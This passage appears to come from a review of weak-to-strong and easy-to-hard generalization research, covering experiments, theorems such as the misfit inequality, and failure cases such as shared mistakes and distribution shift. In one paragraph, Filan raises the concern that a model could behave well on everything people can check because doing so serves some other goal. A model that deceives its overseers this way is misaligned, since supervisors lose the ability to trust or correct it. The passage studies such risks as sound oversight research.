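All three scores are for hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" describe the questions a model was trained on, and "unsupervised" means it received no examples. The SGR therefore measures improvement over the untrained strong model, whereas the PGR measures improvement over the weak supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 50%, the strong model scores 70% before training and 75% after, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR would be 83% and the SGR 50%, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

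The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. With ten high-school science questions in the prompt, the model answered college questions about as well as it did with ten college questions. The result held for models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and for several training methods. It was weaker when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics problems with few steps and tested on ones with many. It also weakened as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, the SGR was 74% after eighth-grade examples and 57% after third-grade ones.

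If labellers mislabel 10% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, a model trained on the easy questions can do better on hard questions than a model trained on the hard ones.

Hase told Filan on the podcast AXRP that he explained the results as elicitation. In his account, the model learns from easy examples what the subject is and that it should answer truthfully, and it relies on what it learned in pretraining for the rest. His group also tried trivial questions, such as how many legs a dog has. These produced roughly half of the effect, so the subject matter of the examples seems to contribute as well.

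Hase described the two setups as ends of a spectrum. In easy-to-hard generalization, labellers know which questions they can answer and label only those, while in weak-to-strong generalization they try to label every question and get many hard ones wrong. He thought clean labels were probably an advantage. His group's models kept improving on hard questions as more easy examples were added, whereas students in the original weak-to-strong experiments could start to copy their supervisor's mistakes if they trained for too long.

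Easy-to-hard generalization seems to model human supervision better than weak-to-strong generalization does in fields such as mathematics, where people usually know when a problem is too hard for them. It fits less well where people are confident but wrong. Someone who prefers a false answer because it sounds true, as in Leike's example, would classify the question as easy and train the model on the false answer. Developers will probably face both situations, so neither setup can replace the other.

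Pretraining leakage can inflate the results of either setup, and Hase and colleagues could not rule it out. Hase told Filan that the results were promising for drawing out abilities a model already has, but that a truly novel task might be different. Filan also worried that a model could behave well on everything people can check because doing so serves some other goal. Good answers to college biology questions are weak evidence of whether a model is doing this. Hase agreed that human values might generalize differently from scientific knowledge, and he wanted to see similar experiments with reward models.

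### Open problems and the need for larger models

These studies made progress on several of the problems Burns and colleagues had listed. Yang and colleagues moved from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. Guo and colleagues reduced the risk of pretraining leakage by using images, and Yang and colleagues did so by using questions newer than the model. The third-grade science questions were a rough substitute for using third graders as supervisors, which was also on the list.

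These experiments made almost no progress on reward modelling, the weakest part of the founding results. The only preference dataset produced scores close to chance, and none of the groups trained an assistant against a weakly supervised reward model. They also did not test whether a student that is very good at predicting its supervisor copies more of the supervisor's errors. Smaller models would have been enough for a first attempt at either experiment. Other researchers did design experiments specifically to make weak supervision fail.

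Access to a frontier model mattered more for questions about scale. The confidence loss had its largest effect when a tiny model supervised GPT-4, and EleutherAI could not reproduce that pairing with an 8-billion-parameter student. Researchers could widen the gap between supervisor and student by choosing a smaller supervisor, but that would not show how a more capable student behaves. Testing whether the founding paper's opposite trends on NLP tasks and in chess continue would require a family of similar models extending to GPT-4's level and beyond, which only a few companies had in 2024.

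## 2024 to 2026: theories of why a student can beat its teacher

Researchers could study the mathematics of weak-to-strong generalization without a frontier model, and universities worked on it more steadily than on any other part of the subject. Two theories appeared in May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and new ones were still coming out in October 2026.

The theories all start from the observation that a student would be no better than its weak teacher if it fit the teacher's labels perfectly. To do better, it must fail to fit some of the labels, and most of those must be wrong. The theories disagree about what keeps the student from fitting every label.

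### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attributed the student's advantage to limits on what it can express, which keep it from fully copying its teacher's errors. Their student is a pretrained network whose internal features stay fixed. Training adjusts only the last layer, which turns those features into a number, such as a score for an essay. A model's error is the average squared difference between its numbers and the correct ones. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's numbers and its teacher's.

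The result needs two assumptions. The first is convexity: if the student can produce two functions, it can also produce any weighted average of them. This holds for a linear last layer. The second is that the correct function is among those the student can produce. Then

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

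The proof is geometric. Picture every function as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the functions. The functions the student can produce form a convex region. The correct function $g$ lies inside it, and the teacher $w$ may lie outside. Training selects the point $s$ in the region that is closest to $w$. Expanding the square gives

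$$\|w-g\|^2 = \|s-g\|^2 + \|w-s\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\ s-w\rangle$$

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. To check this, take a small step of size $t$ from $s$ towards $g$. Convexity keeps the new point inside the region, so it cannot be closer to $w$ than $s$ is:

$$\|s-w\|^2 + 2t\,\langle g-s,\ s-w\rangle + t^2\|g-s\|^2 \ \ge\ \|s-w\|^2$$

Subtracting $\|s-w\|^2$, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\langle g-s,\ s-w\rangle \ge 0$. The angle at $s$ in the triangle formed by $g$, $s$ and $w$ is therefore at least 90°. If the last layer is linear, the region is flat, so the angle is exactly 90° and the gain equals the misfit by Pythagoras' theorem.

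In the flat case, the student copies only the part of the teacher's error that its own features can express. This fits one of the founding experiments, in which a simulated supervisor used some of the student's own features and the student hardly improved on it. The match is loose because that experiment used classifiers, while the theorem is about predicting numbers.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that can only approximate the correct function and sees a limited number of weak labels. This version adds error terms to the inequality. One grows with the square root of the student's lowest achievable error, so if that error is 0.01, the term is on the order of 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example above.

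In simulations with small networks, the gain was "more or less exactly" the misfit. Two small language models of an older type largely followed the same trend. One student, with 110 million parameters, scored essays by people learning English, and the other, with 335 million, rated French reviews of public services.

The inequality also suggests a way to choose among several teachers without correct answers for the student's data, by taking the teacher whose own error minus the misfit is smallest. Charikar and colleagues tried this with eight teachers on each of three sets of molecules. The rule found the best student on two sets, but on the third it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. On one set, the teacher's error minus the misfit fell as low as −0.89, though a squared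 error can't be negative. The extra error terms clearly matter outside simulations, and the rule is better for ranking students than for predicting their errors.

A harder problem for superhuman models is that misfit alone doesn't show which network is more accurate. When the researchers swapped the two networks, so that the better one taught the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same thing happened when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned poorer features than the smaller one. A supervisor who sees a misfit of 0.10 can read it as an improvement only after establishing that the student's features suit the task, which is much of what people would be trying to find out about a superhuman model.

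Most of the founding experiments used yes-or-no questions, which the original theorem does not cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to such questions. The extension relies on squared distance being one of a family of measures called *Bregman divergences*. Each comes from a bowl-shaped function $\psi$, and the divergence from $y$ to $x$ is the height of $\psi(x)$ above the line tangent to $\psi$ at $y$. A version of Pythagoras' inequality holds for these measures, so the same proof works.

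The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. It differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by an amount that depends only on the correct answers. The student's cross-entropy with the correct answers is therefore at most the teacher's cross-entropy minus the KL divergence between student and teacher.

The size of that divergence depends on which model it is measured from. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.64 measured from the teacher and 1.61 measured from the student. Ordinary training minimises the first, but the theorem requires training that minimises the second. It also requires convexity, which an ordinary classifier's last layer lacks because the average of two such layers is usually not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained a weighted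 average of many last layers, which leaves an error that shrinks as the number of layers grows. With about 100 layers, the misfit matched the gain well on real language and image datasets. This supports the mathematics, but Burns and colleagues used a different training method. Somerstep and colleagues, who treated the problem as transfer learning, stressed the limits of naive fine-tuning itself.

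### Mislabelled examples with correctly labelled neighbours

The misfit inequality takes the student's features as given and does not explain why they would fail to express the teacher's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offered an explanation based on similarity between examples. (The lead author, Hunter Lang of MIT, is not the Lang of the debate experiments.) One of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants partly funded the work.

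Their main example is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" is more common, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could learn this rule exactly, without improving on it. The rule's mistakes are harder to copy for a student built on a language model that represents the meaning of a text. For example, the rule wrongly labels a review that complains of an "incredible waste of time" as positive, but that review means much the same as many negative reviews the rule labels correctly. To copy the mistake, the student would have to give different answers to texts it represents in almost the same way.

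The theory makes this precise with two quantities. A student is *robust* at an example if it gives the same answer to all of that example's neighbours, such as paraphrases of a review. *Expansion* ($c$) measures how well correctly labelled examples connect to mislabelled ones. If $c$ = 0.8, any large enough group that the theory considers, say half of the correctly labelled reviews, must have neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. A robust student that agrees with the correct labels will then give the same answers to many mislabelled neighbours.

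For examples that share the same true answer, the bound is

$$\text{student's error} \le D + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P$$

where $D$ is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels, $\alpha$ is how often those labels are wrong, and $P$ is the share of examples at which the student is not robust. Without the neighbours, the most anyone could guarantee is $D+\alpha$, because the student's disagreements might all be new mistakes. Once $c$ exceeds two thirds, the middle term becomes negative. For negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured $\alpha$ = 0.11, $c$ = 0.848 and $D$ = 0.12. With a perfectly robust student, the bound comes to 0.12 − 0.03, or 0.09, which is already below the rule's error. A tighter version in the paper gives 0.05.

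| Film reviews | Rule's error | Predicted limit on the student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, skipped by the rule | – | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, skipped by the rule | – | 33% | 29% |

The theory correctly separated the case in which the student improved on its labels from the case in which it did not. It also accounts for the last two rows, where the student did much better than guessing on reviews unlike any it had trained on. This is a real test on language, but a narrow one, because the teacher was a two-word rule and the student was a simple classifier on top of a small language model. Finding the worst-connected group exactly is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues estimated expansion with a heuristic, using paraphrases from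 GPT-4 and a smaller model. Earlier theories of this kind required a student that almost never changes its answer between neighbours. They also proved versions for a student that is consistent only on average, which is closer to how real models behave.

The bound assumes that the weak labels are right more than half the time for every true answer, and that wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. Human labels for superhuman work might not meet either condition. If reviewers approve every program with a certain subtle flaw, the nearest neighbours of such a program may be others with the same flaw and the same wrong label. A robust student would then learn the mistake more thoroughly. The student could still correct the mistake if its representations placed these programs near ones whose flaws reviewers had caught. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer may differ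 between kinds of flaw.

### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

A student that could express all of its teacher's mistakes might still beat the teacher if it learned the correct part first. Burns and colleagues had seen the student's accuracy rise and then fall during training when the gap between teacher and student was large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) worked out how much stopping training at the right time can achieve in a very simple network.

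Their *random-feature networks* have two layers. The first is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The student's only advantage over the teacher is its greater width, and neither is pretrained. The teacher performs as well as a network of its width can with unlimited correct data. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and trains on the teacher's answers.

This student would reproduce the teacher exactly if training never stopped, but it learns the simple components of a function much faster than the complicated ones. The teacher's mistakes are mostly in components near the limit of the teacher's capacity. When the target function is simpler than those components, there is a period during training when the student has learned the target but not yet the mistakes.

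Oliveira and Paquette scaled the problem so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. The student's error is then at least the square of the teacher's, no matter when the student's training stops. For targets with a single level of complexity, stopping at the right time brings the student's error within a constant factor of this limit. With 100 input dimensions, a quadratic target and a teacher with a million neurons, the teacher's error would be on the order of 0.01 and the best student's on the order of 0.0001. Medvedev and colleagues had introduced this setup in 2025 and proved the same lower limit.

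The student improves less on its teacher when the target mixes simple and complicated components. In one example, the student took so long to learn a small complicated component that it had started to copy the teacher's mistakes on the main one, so its lowest error was the teacher's error to the power 5/3 rather than 2. In another, the target had a component too complicated for the teacher, and no stopping time improved on the teacher's error by more than a constant factor. Oliveira and Paquette concluded that the student "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent".

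That limit may not apply to human supervision of superhuman models, because the student in the theory has no pretraining from which to recover the missing part. The theory describes how a student can filter out a teacher's mistakes, but it does not cover elicitation. Its exact formulas depend on an unproved approximation, which matched simulations with up to 28 input dimensions, and there were no tests on language models. The prediction that early stopping helps agrees with the founding experiments. However, the best stopping time depends on how complicated the correct function is, and a supervisor who does not know that function would have to guess.

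Early stopping is not always necessary. Wu and Sahai (2025) studied *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new examples. This is possible because a student can match its teacher on a limited set of examples without matching it everywhere. According to Oliveira and Paquette, the student in Wu and Sahai's simplified classification problem goes from random guessing to perfect generalization as the conditions change.

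### Teachers and students that err in different directions

The random-feature teacher makes mistakes because it is too small. But Burns and colleagues had also found gains on easier tasks, for which the small model seemed capable enough. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain those gains. In its theory, both models can represent the task almost perfectly, and the teacher makes mistakes because it learned from a small number of noisy labels.

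They illustrate the idea with a classifier that identifies the make of a car. The teacher uses the design of the whole car, which takes many features to describe, while the student uses the logo, which takes few. Noise in the teacher's training data makes it misjudge certain designs. Those designs have almost nothing to do with the logos, so the mistakes are effectively random relative to the features the student uses, and they average out over many examples.

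The amount of information a model uses for a task is its *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent features that matter. Let $d_w$ be this number for the teacher, $d_s$ for the student and $d_\cap$ the overlap between the two sets of features. If the student trains on $N$ weak labels, and the features follow a normal distribution, then the error due to noise shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\text{student's noise error}}{\text{teacher's noise error}} = \frac{d_\cap + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_\cap)}{d_w}$$

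The student inherits all of the teacher's noise where their features overlap. Elsewhere, that noise shrinks towards zero as the number of weak labels grows. With 200 teacher features, 100 student features and 10,000 weak labels, the student has about 6% of the teacher's noise error if 10 features overlap and about 46% if 90 do. When noise is the only important source of error, the PGR is at least one minus this fraction, or at least 94% and 54% respectively.

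Simulations by Dong and colleagues matched the formulas and showed the limits of the student's advantage. With high overlap, the student beat its teacher but did worse than the same strong model trained directly on the few noisy labels used to train the teacher, so the teacher was unnecessary. When the labels had little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher at all. The researchers also trained an image model to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces, using labels from five weaker models. The recovered gap was closely related to the overlap and to the models' intrinsic dimensions. They also reported support from a sentiment-classification task and noted that Goel and colleagues had independently found smaller weak-to-strong gains between more similar models.

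This prediction is among the more useful ones because researchers can estimate overlap without knowing the correct answers. As with imitation saliency, the worry for human supervision is that future models' features may overlap heavily with the concepts people use to judge answers. The theory also assumes that the teacher's mistakes come from noise, which more labels can average out. If people's mistakes come from a consistent bias instead, more labels would only teach the student that bias more reliably.

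### Pretraining as a head start

None of these theories models pretraining itself, although elicitation depends on knowledge the student gained during it. Two papers from May 2026 tried to include it. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization and when during pretraining the effect appears.

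In one mathematical model, an input is a long list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer depends on only one direction $v_*$ in that space. The teacher uses a somewhat different direction, and the student has to find a direction $u$ close to $v_*$. The data vary most along one direction, which pretraining finds without labels by using principal component analysis. Pretraining helps to the extent that the direction it finds is close to $v_*$.

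The researchers assumed a hard task, in which the answer shows no overall linear or quadratic trend. In a space with many dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to $v_*$. A student that starts there makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of training examples grows only in proportion to $d$. This follows from a result the researchers adapted from Jones-McCormick and colleagues.

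A pretrained student can start inside a region around $v_*$ where training works. Within it, Yao and colleagues proved that

$$\langle \nabla L(u),\ u-v_*\rangle \ \ge\ \mu\,\|u-v_*\|^2 - \phi\,\|u-v_*\|$$

Here $L$ is the student's loss on the weak labels, and training moves $u$ against its gradient $\nabla L(u)$. The first term on the right is a pull of strength $\mu$ towards the correct direction. The second is the most that the teacher's bias, $\phi$, can oppose this pull. The pull is stronger than the bias when $u$ is far from $v_*$, but the bias can cancel it when $u$ is closer.

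Their main theorem follows the student through training. It assumes that the data's main direction is strong enough to detect and close enough to $v_*$, that the teacher's bias is small compared with $\mu$, and that the training steps are small. With high probability the student then stays inside the region. The bound on its expected squared distance from $v_*$ falls from its value at the edge of the region towards a floor of

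$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $\delta$ sets the step size and $G$ limits the randomness of each step. Smaller steps reduce the first part of the floor, but the second depends only on the teacher's bias and the strength of the pull.

The proof can show a student beating its teacher only if the teacher's direction lies outside the region. A student identical to the teacher has zero gradient, so if the teacher's direction is inside the region, the inequality above puts it within $\phi/\mu$ of $v_*$. The floor is then at least twice the teacher's squared distance from $v_*$, which is too high to guarantee that the student beats the teacher. For three example functions, the region that the proof guarantees reaches 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from $v_*$, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees. In long simulations, the student drifted back towards the teacher's level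 after overtaking it, as the founding experiments would suggest.

The same paper contains the largest test on language models of any theory in this group. Yao and colleagues built students from 154 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of pretraining) of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Models from the same two families with about a billion parameters acted as supervisors. Each student had to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, the reward-modelling task that had produced the worst results in December 2023. Students built on early checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did badly. With later checkpoints, students' performance rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off with some fluctuation.

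This is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization depends on how far pretraining has gone, but weaker evidence for the particular mechanism in the theory, since a large model that has barely begun pretraining is not yet stronger than its fully trained supervisor. A checkpoint's accuracy with a linear probe also predicted the result very well, explaining about 90% of the variation for Pythia on harmlessness. But the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of frozen models, so features that work well with correct labels could be expected to work well with weak labels too. For a superhuman model, the theory requires that pretraining has already brought it close to the concept people want and that human bias is small, but it offers no way to check either condition without correct answers.

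### Eliciting a feature the student half knows

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the student vaguer prior knowledge and studied how training makes it precise. They also considered what happens to the student's other knowledge, since an assistant that learned one task but forgot the others would be of little use.

Their correct reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. Pretraining gives the student a smaller subspace of $r$ dimensions in which each direction lies, but not the exact direction for the task it is about to learn. The weak model is a small network that specialises in this task and has already learned the task's direction almost exactly. The student generates its own inputs, nearly all within the relevant subspace, and the weak model scores them. Training then uses a nonlinear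 transformation of those scores.

Under these assumptions, the student's neurons for the task line up with the correct direction after roughly $r^{3/2}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number depends on the dimension of the small subspace, not the full space. In the paper's simulation, $d$ was 1,024 and $r$ was 128, so $r^{3/2}$ is about 1,450, while the corresponding estimate for training the weak model is about 130 million. After 10,000 steps, the simulated neurons that started in favourable positions reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect.

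A second result is that the student keeps its features for the other tasks if those tasks have enough neurons or carry little enough weight in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels does worse in this model because neurons for a similar task drift towards the new task before the student has learned it, and the old feature disappears. In the simulation, those neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the new task, while the target neurons had still not converged after 20 million steps.

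In the weak-to-strong case, the student chooses inputs close to the task, while ordinary fine-tuning in the paper uses inputs from the whole space, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. If a person could correctly answer the questions the student chose, training on those answers would presumably work at least as well. The theorem supports the idea that a model's existing knowledge can help it learn a lot from a little supervision, if the supervision concentrates on the right subject.

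Awano and Suzuki also use "surpass" in a different sense from Burns and colleagues. Their student surpasses the weak model because it learns the weak model's task and keeps abilities the weak model never had. The theorem does not guarantee that the student's alignment error on that task will be lower than the weak model's own errors. It covers supervisors that are narrow but accurate, such as specialists, but not people whose judgments are often wrong. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the proofs cover the directions the network learns, not the accuracy of its final reward predictions. Awano and Suzuki suggested that penalizing the final layer for moving away from its starting values might extend the result to those predictions, much as companies limit how far RLHF can move an assistant from its original behaviour.

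## 2024 to 2026: experiments on where weak supervision fails

The theories explain a student's advantage by assuming conditions that human supervisors may not meet. A theory might require, for example, that the student's features differ from the supervisor's, or that the supervisor's mistakes be scattered among correct labels. From 2024, several groups ran experiments that deliberately violated such conditions. Burns and colleagues had invited this work by asking others to look for further differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models.

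### Shared mistakes

A student is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes and how this affects weak-to-strong training.

Simple agreement is a poor measure because accurate models agree often anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will give the same answer to 82% of yes-or-no questions. The researchers' own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for this:

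$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

To find $c_{\text{obs}}$, imagine that each model picks an option at random, according to the probabilities it gives them. The average chance that both pick the same option is $c_{\text{obs}}$. The chance for two unrelated models of the same accuracy is $c_{\text{exp}}$. For questions with $m$ options, it is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

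where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option. If these are 0.8 and 0.6 on yes-or-no questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.48 + 0.08, or 0.56. An observed agreement of 0.78 then gives a similarity of 0.22/0.44, or 0.5. Unrelated models score 0.

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Goel and colleagues used each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) to train three students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 of the founding paper's NLP tasks. The more a student resembled its supervisor before training, the less it gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation arises because a student that starts out far less accurate than its fine-tuned supervisor disagrees with it often and also has a lot to gain. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation shrank to −0.35, which is still statistically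 significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

| Average over 12 pairs and 15 tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and correctly trained student combined | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. The last row is the accuracy a student could reach by combining everything the other two models got right, and it is higher than the usual strong ceiling. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues concluded that a weak supervisor can pass on its own knowledge as well as elicit what the student already knows. The result is encouraging for the method, although some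 of the 42% may be luck, since two training runs of the same model can differ on close questions.

Their other main finding, which is less encouraging, is that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. AI judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Replacing human supervisors with AI ones could therefore make shared errors harder to notice.

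However, the comparison was between models of similar ability, whereas weak-to-strong training pairs a weak supervisor with a stronger student. In the founding experiments, larger students copied fewer of a small supervisor's errors. For human supervision, the most important question is how closely very capable models' mistakes will resemble people's. Goel and colleagues cited early evidence from image classifiers that models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. If language models show the same trend, imitation saliency will become a more serious problem.

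### Unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test questions all came from the same source, but people may have to judge work unlike anything they learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compared this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

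The researchers used the same models as one of the original image experiments, with AlexNet supervising DINO ViT-B/8. AlexNet learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled corrupted ones for the student. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. The researchers also tried three datasets in which the images came from different places or times.

| Images (what changed) | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, RAVEN with three supervisors | Student, correct labels |
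|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (nothing) | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Wild animals (camera location) | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples (hospital) | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images (time) | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

On the three shifted datasets, naive training had an average PGR of less than 2%, compared with about 61% on ImageNet. The confidence loss raised the average only to 2.8%. The student could evidently do these tasks, since training on correct labels made it far more accurate, but training on the weak labels did not elicit that ability.

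Jeon and colleagues proposed RAVEN as a remedy. The student starts with examples on which several supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it learns the task. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even without access to the ground-truth labels. RAVEN raised the average PGR to 16%, but averaging the three supervisors already achieved 10%. The supervisors differed only in their random starting points, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledged may not capture the diversity of human experts. Weighting also cannot remove a mistake that every supervisor makes.

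The results on language were milder. When Qwen2.5 0.5B supervised Qwen2.5 7B on product reviews, the naive PGR was 30% with unfamiliar reviewers and 53% with familiar ones. The researchers also trained an assistant on weakly labelled preferences, whereas Burns and colleagues had only measured the accuracy of reward models. When a supervisor trained on helpfulness data labelled which replies were more harmless, the PGR was 22%, almost the same as the 23% with a supervisor trained on harmlessness data. The comparison favours the first case, which had three times as many training examples.

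The mix of training examples can cause errors even on a familiar subject. Photographs of cows usually show pasture and those of camels usually show desert, so a model may learn to rely on the background. The exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extended Dong and colleagues' theory of noisy teachers to this situation.

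Let $\eta_w$, $\eta_s$ and $\eta_t$ be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test. In the simplest case, the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weak labels. Their errors are then proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p + (\eta_t-\eta_w)^2R \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_s-\eta_w)^2R$$

Here $p$ is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and $R$ is the distance between the two groups relative to the variation within them. If the student's data has the same mix as the supervisor's, the student always does better than the supervisor. But if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test, the supervisor's error is $p + 0.01R$ and the student's is $1 + 0.09R$. The student then does worse once $R$ exceeds $12.5(p-1)$,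 no matter how many weak labels it has. This happens because the student learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's own mix of photographs, while the supervisor's background errors cancel best in the mix the supervisor learned from.

An odd consequence is that balancing only the student's data can reduce the student's advantage over its supervisor. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with five pretrained image models on four datasets. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students outperformed it on all four datasets if their own data was equally skewed, but their advantage shrank as their data became more balanced.

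As a remedy, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the weak labels less harshly. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a relative 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. Like the founding paper's confidence loss, the method relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right. Liu and colleagues also pointed out that developers can often control the mix of the student's data. This is useful for ordinary tasks, but hard to do when the supervisors have never seen similar work.

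### Training directly on weak answers

In the studies so far, training on weak labels mostly helped under the right conditions. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues argued in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025) that training on weak labels is itself the wrong approach. OpenAI supported their work with a gift.

Their theory treats a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas. Alignment means choosing one of them. The weak model has the right concept but carries it out badly, while the strong model is capable but has not settled on a concept. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student from its starting point towards the weak answers. If $\eta$ is the strength with which training holds it back, then

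$$\text{student's error} \ \ge\ \left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_s^2$$

where $b_w^2$ and $b_s^2$ are the squared biases of the weak model and the untrained strong model. (The full bound has a third term, which is never negative.) No choice of $\eta$ removes both biases. If each is 0.2, the right-hand side is at least 0.1. That still leaves room for the student to beat a supervisor with an error of 0.2, so the theorem does not contradict the founding results. It means that the student can't reach the correct answers this way, even with unlimited weak labels.

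The proposed alternative is *refinement*, in which the strong model is given several weak answers in its prompt, infers what they have in common and writes new answers to the other questions. The strong model is then trained on the new answers. In one example, the aim was to teach a model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon 7B, answered John Wayne in pirate style. GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted with other pirate answers, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. In the theory, the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly when the supervisor is weaker.

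The researchers compared refinement with the founding paper's methods by training GPT-4o mini on the pirate task. GPT-4o then scored the trained models' answers out of 10 on a small version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B as supervisor | Style | Accuracy, Mistral 7B as supervisor | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
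| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.9 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Bootstrapping taught the student the style but also many of the mistakes. The substitute for the confidence loss taught fewer mistakes but less of the style. It is a doubtful test of the original loss because OpenAI did not allow outsiders to change its models' loss, so Somerstep and colleagues gave the student each question twice, once with the weak answer and once with the student's own. On mathematics, training on weak solutions often made GPT-3.5 Turbo substantially worse, while training on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o mini improved little even with refined solutions.

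Somerstep and colleagues also objected to how the field measures success. They argued that weak-to-strong generalization occurs only if the student beats the same strong model without any weak supervision, and they wrote that the founding paper did not make this comparison. This criticism is too harsh, because Burns and colleagues did make the comparison for chess and some of the NLP tasks, although the PGR does not include it. Goel and colleagues' students passed the stricter test, rising from 75.1% to 82.5% on average.

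The choice of student model probably explains part of the disagreement. The founding experiments used base models, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini were already fully trained commercial models that could solve mathematics problems when asked. They therefore had less untapped ability for weak answers to elicit, and more existing skill that those answers could damage.

### A student with a conflicting goal

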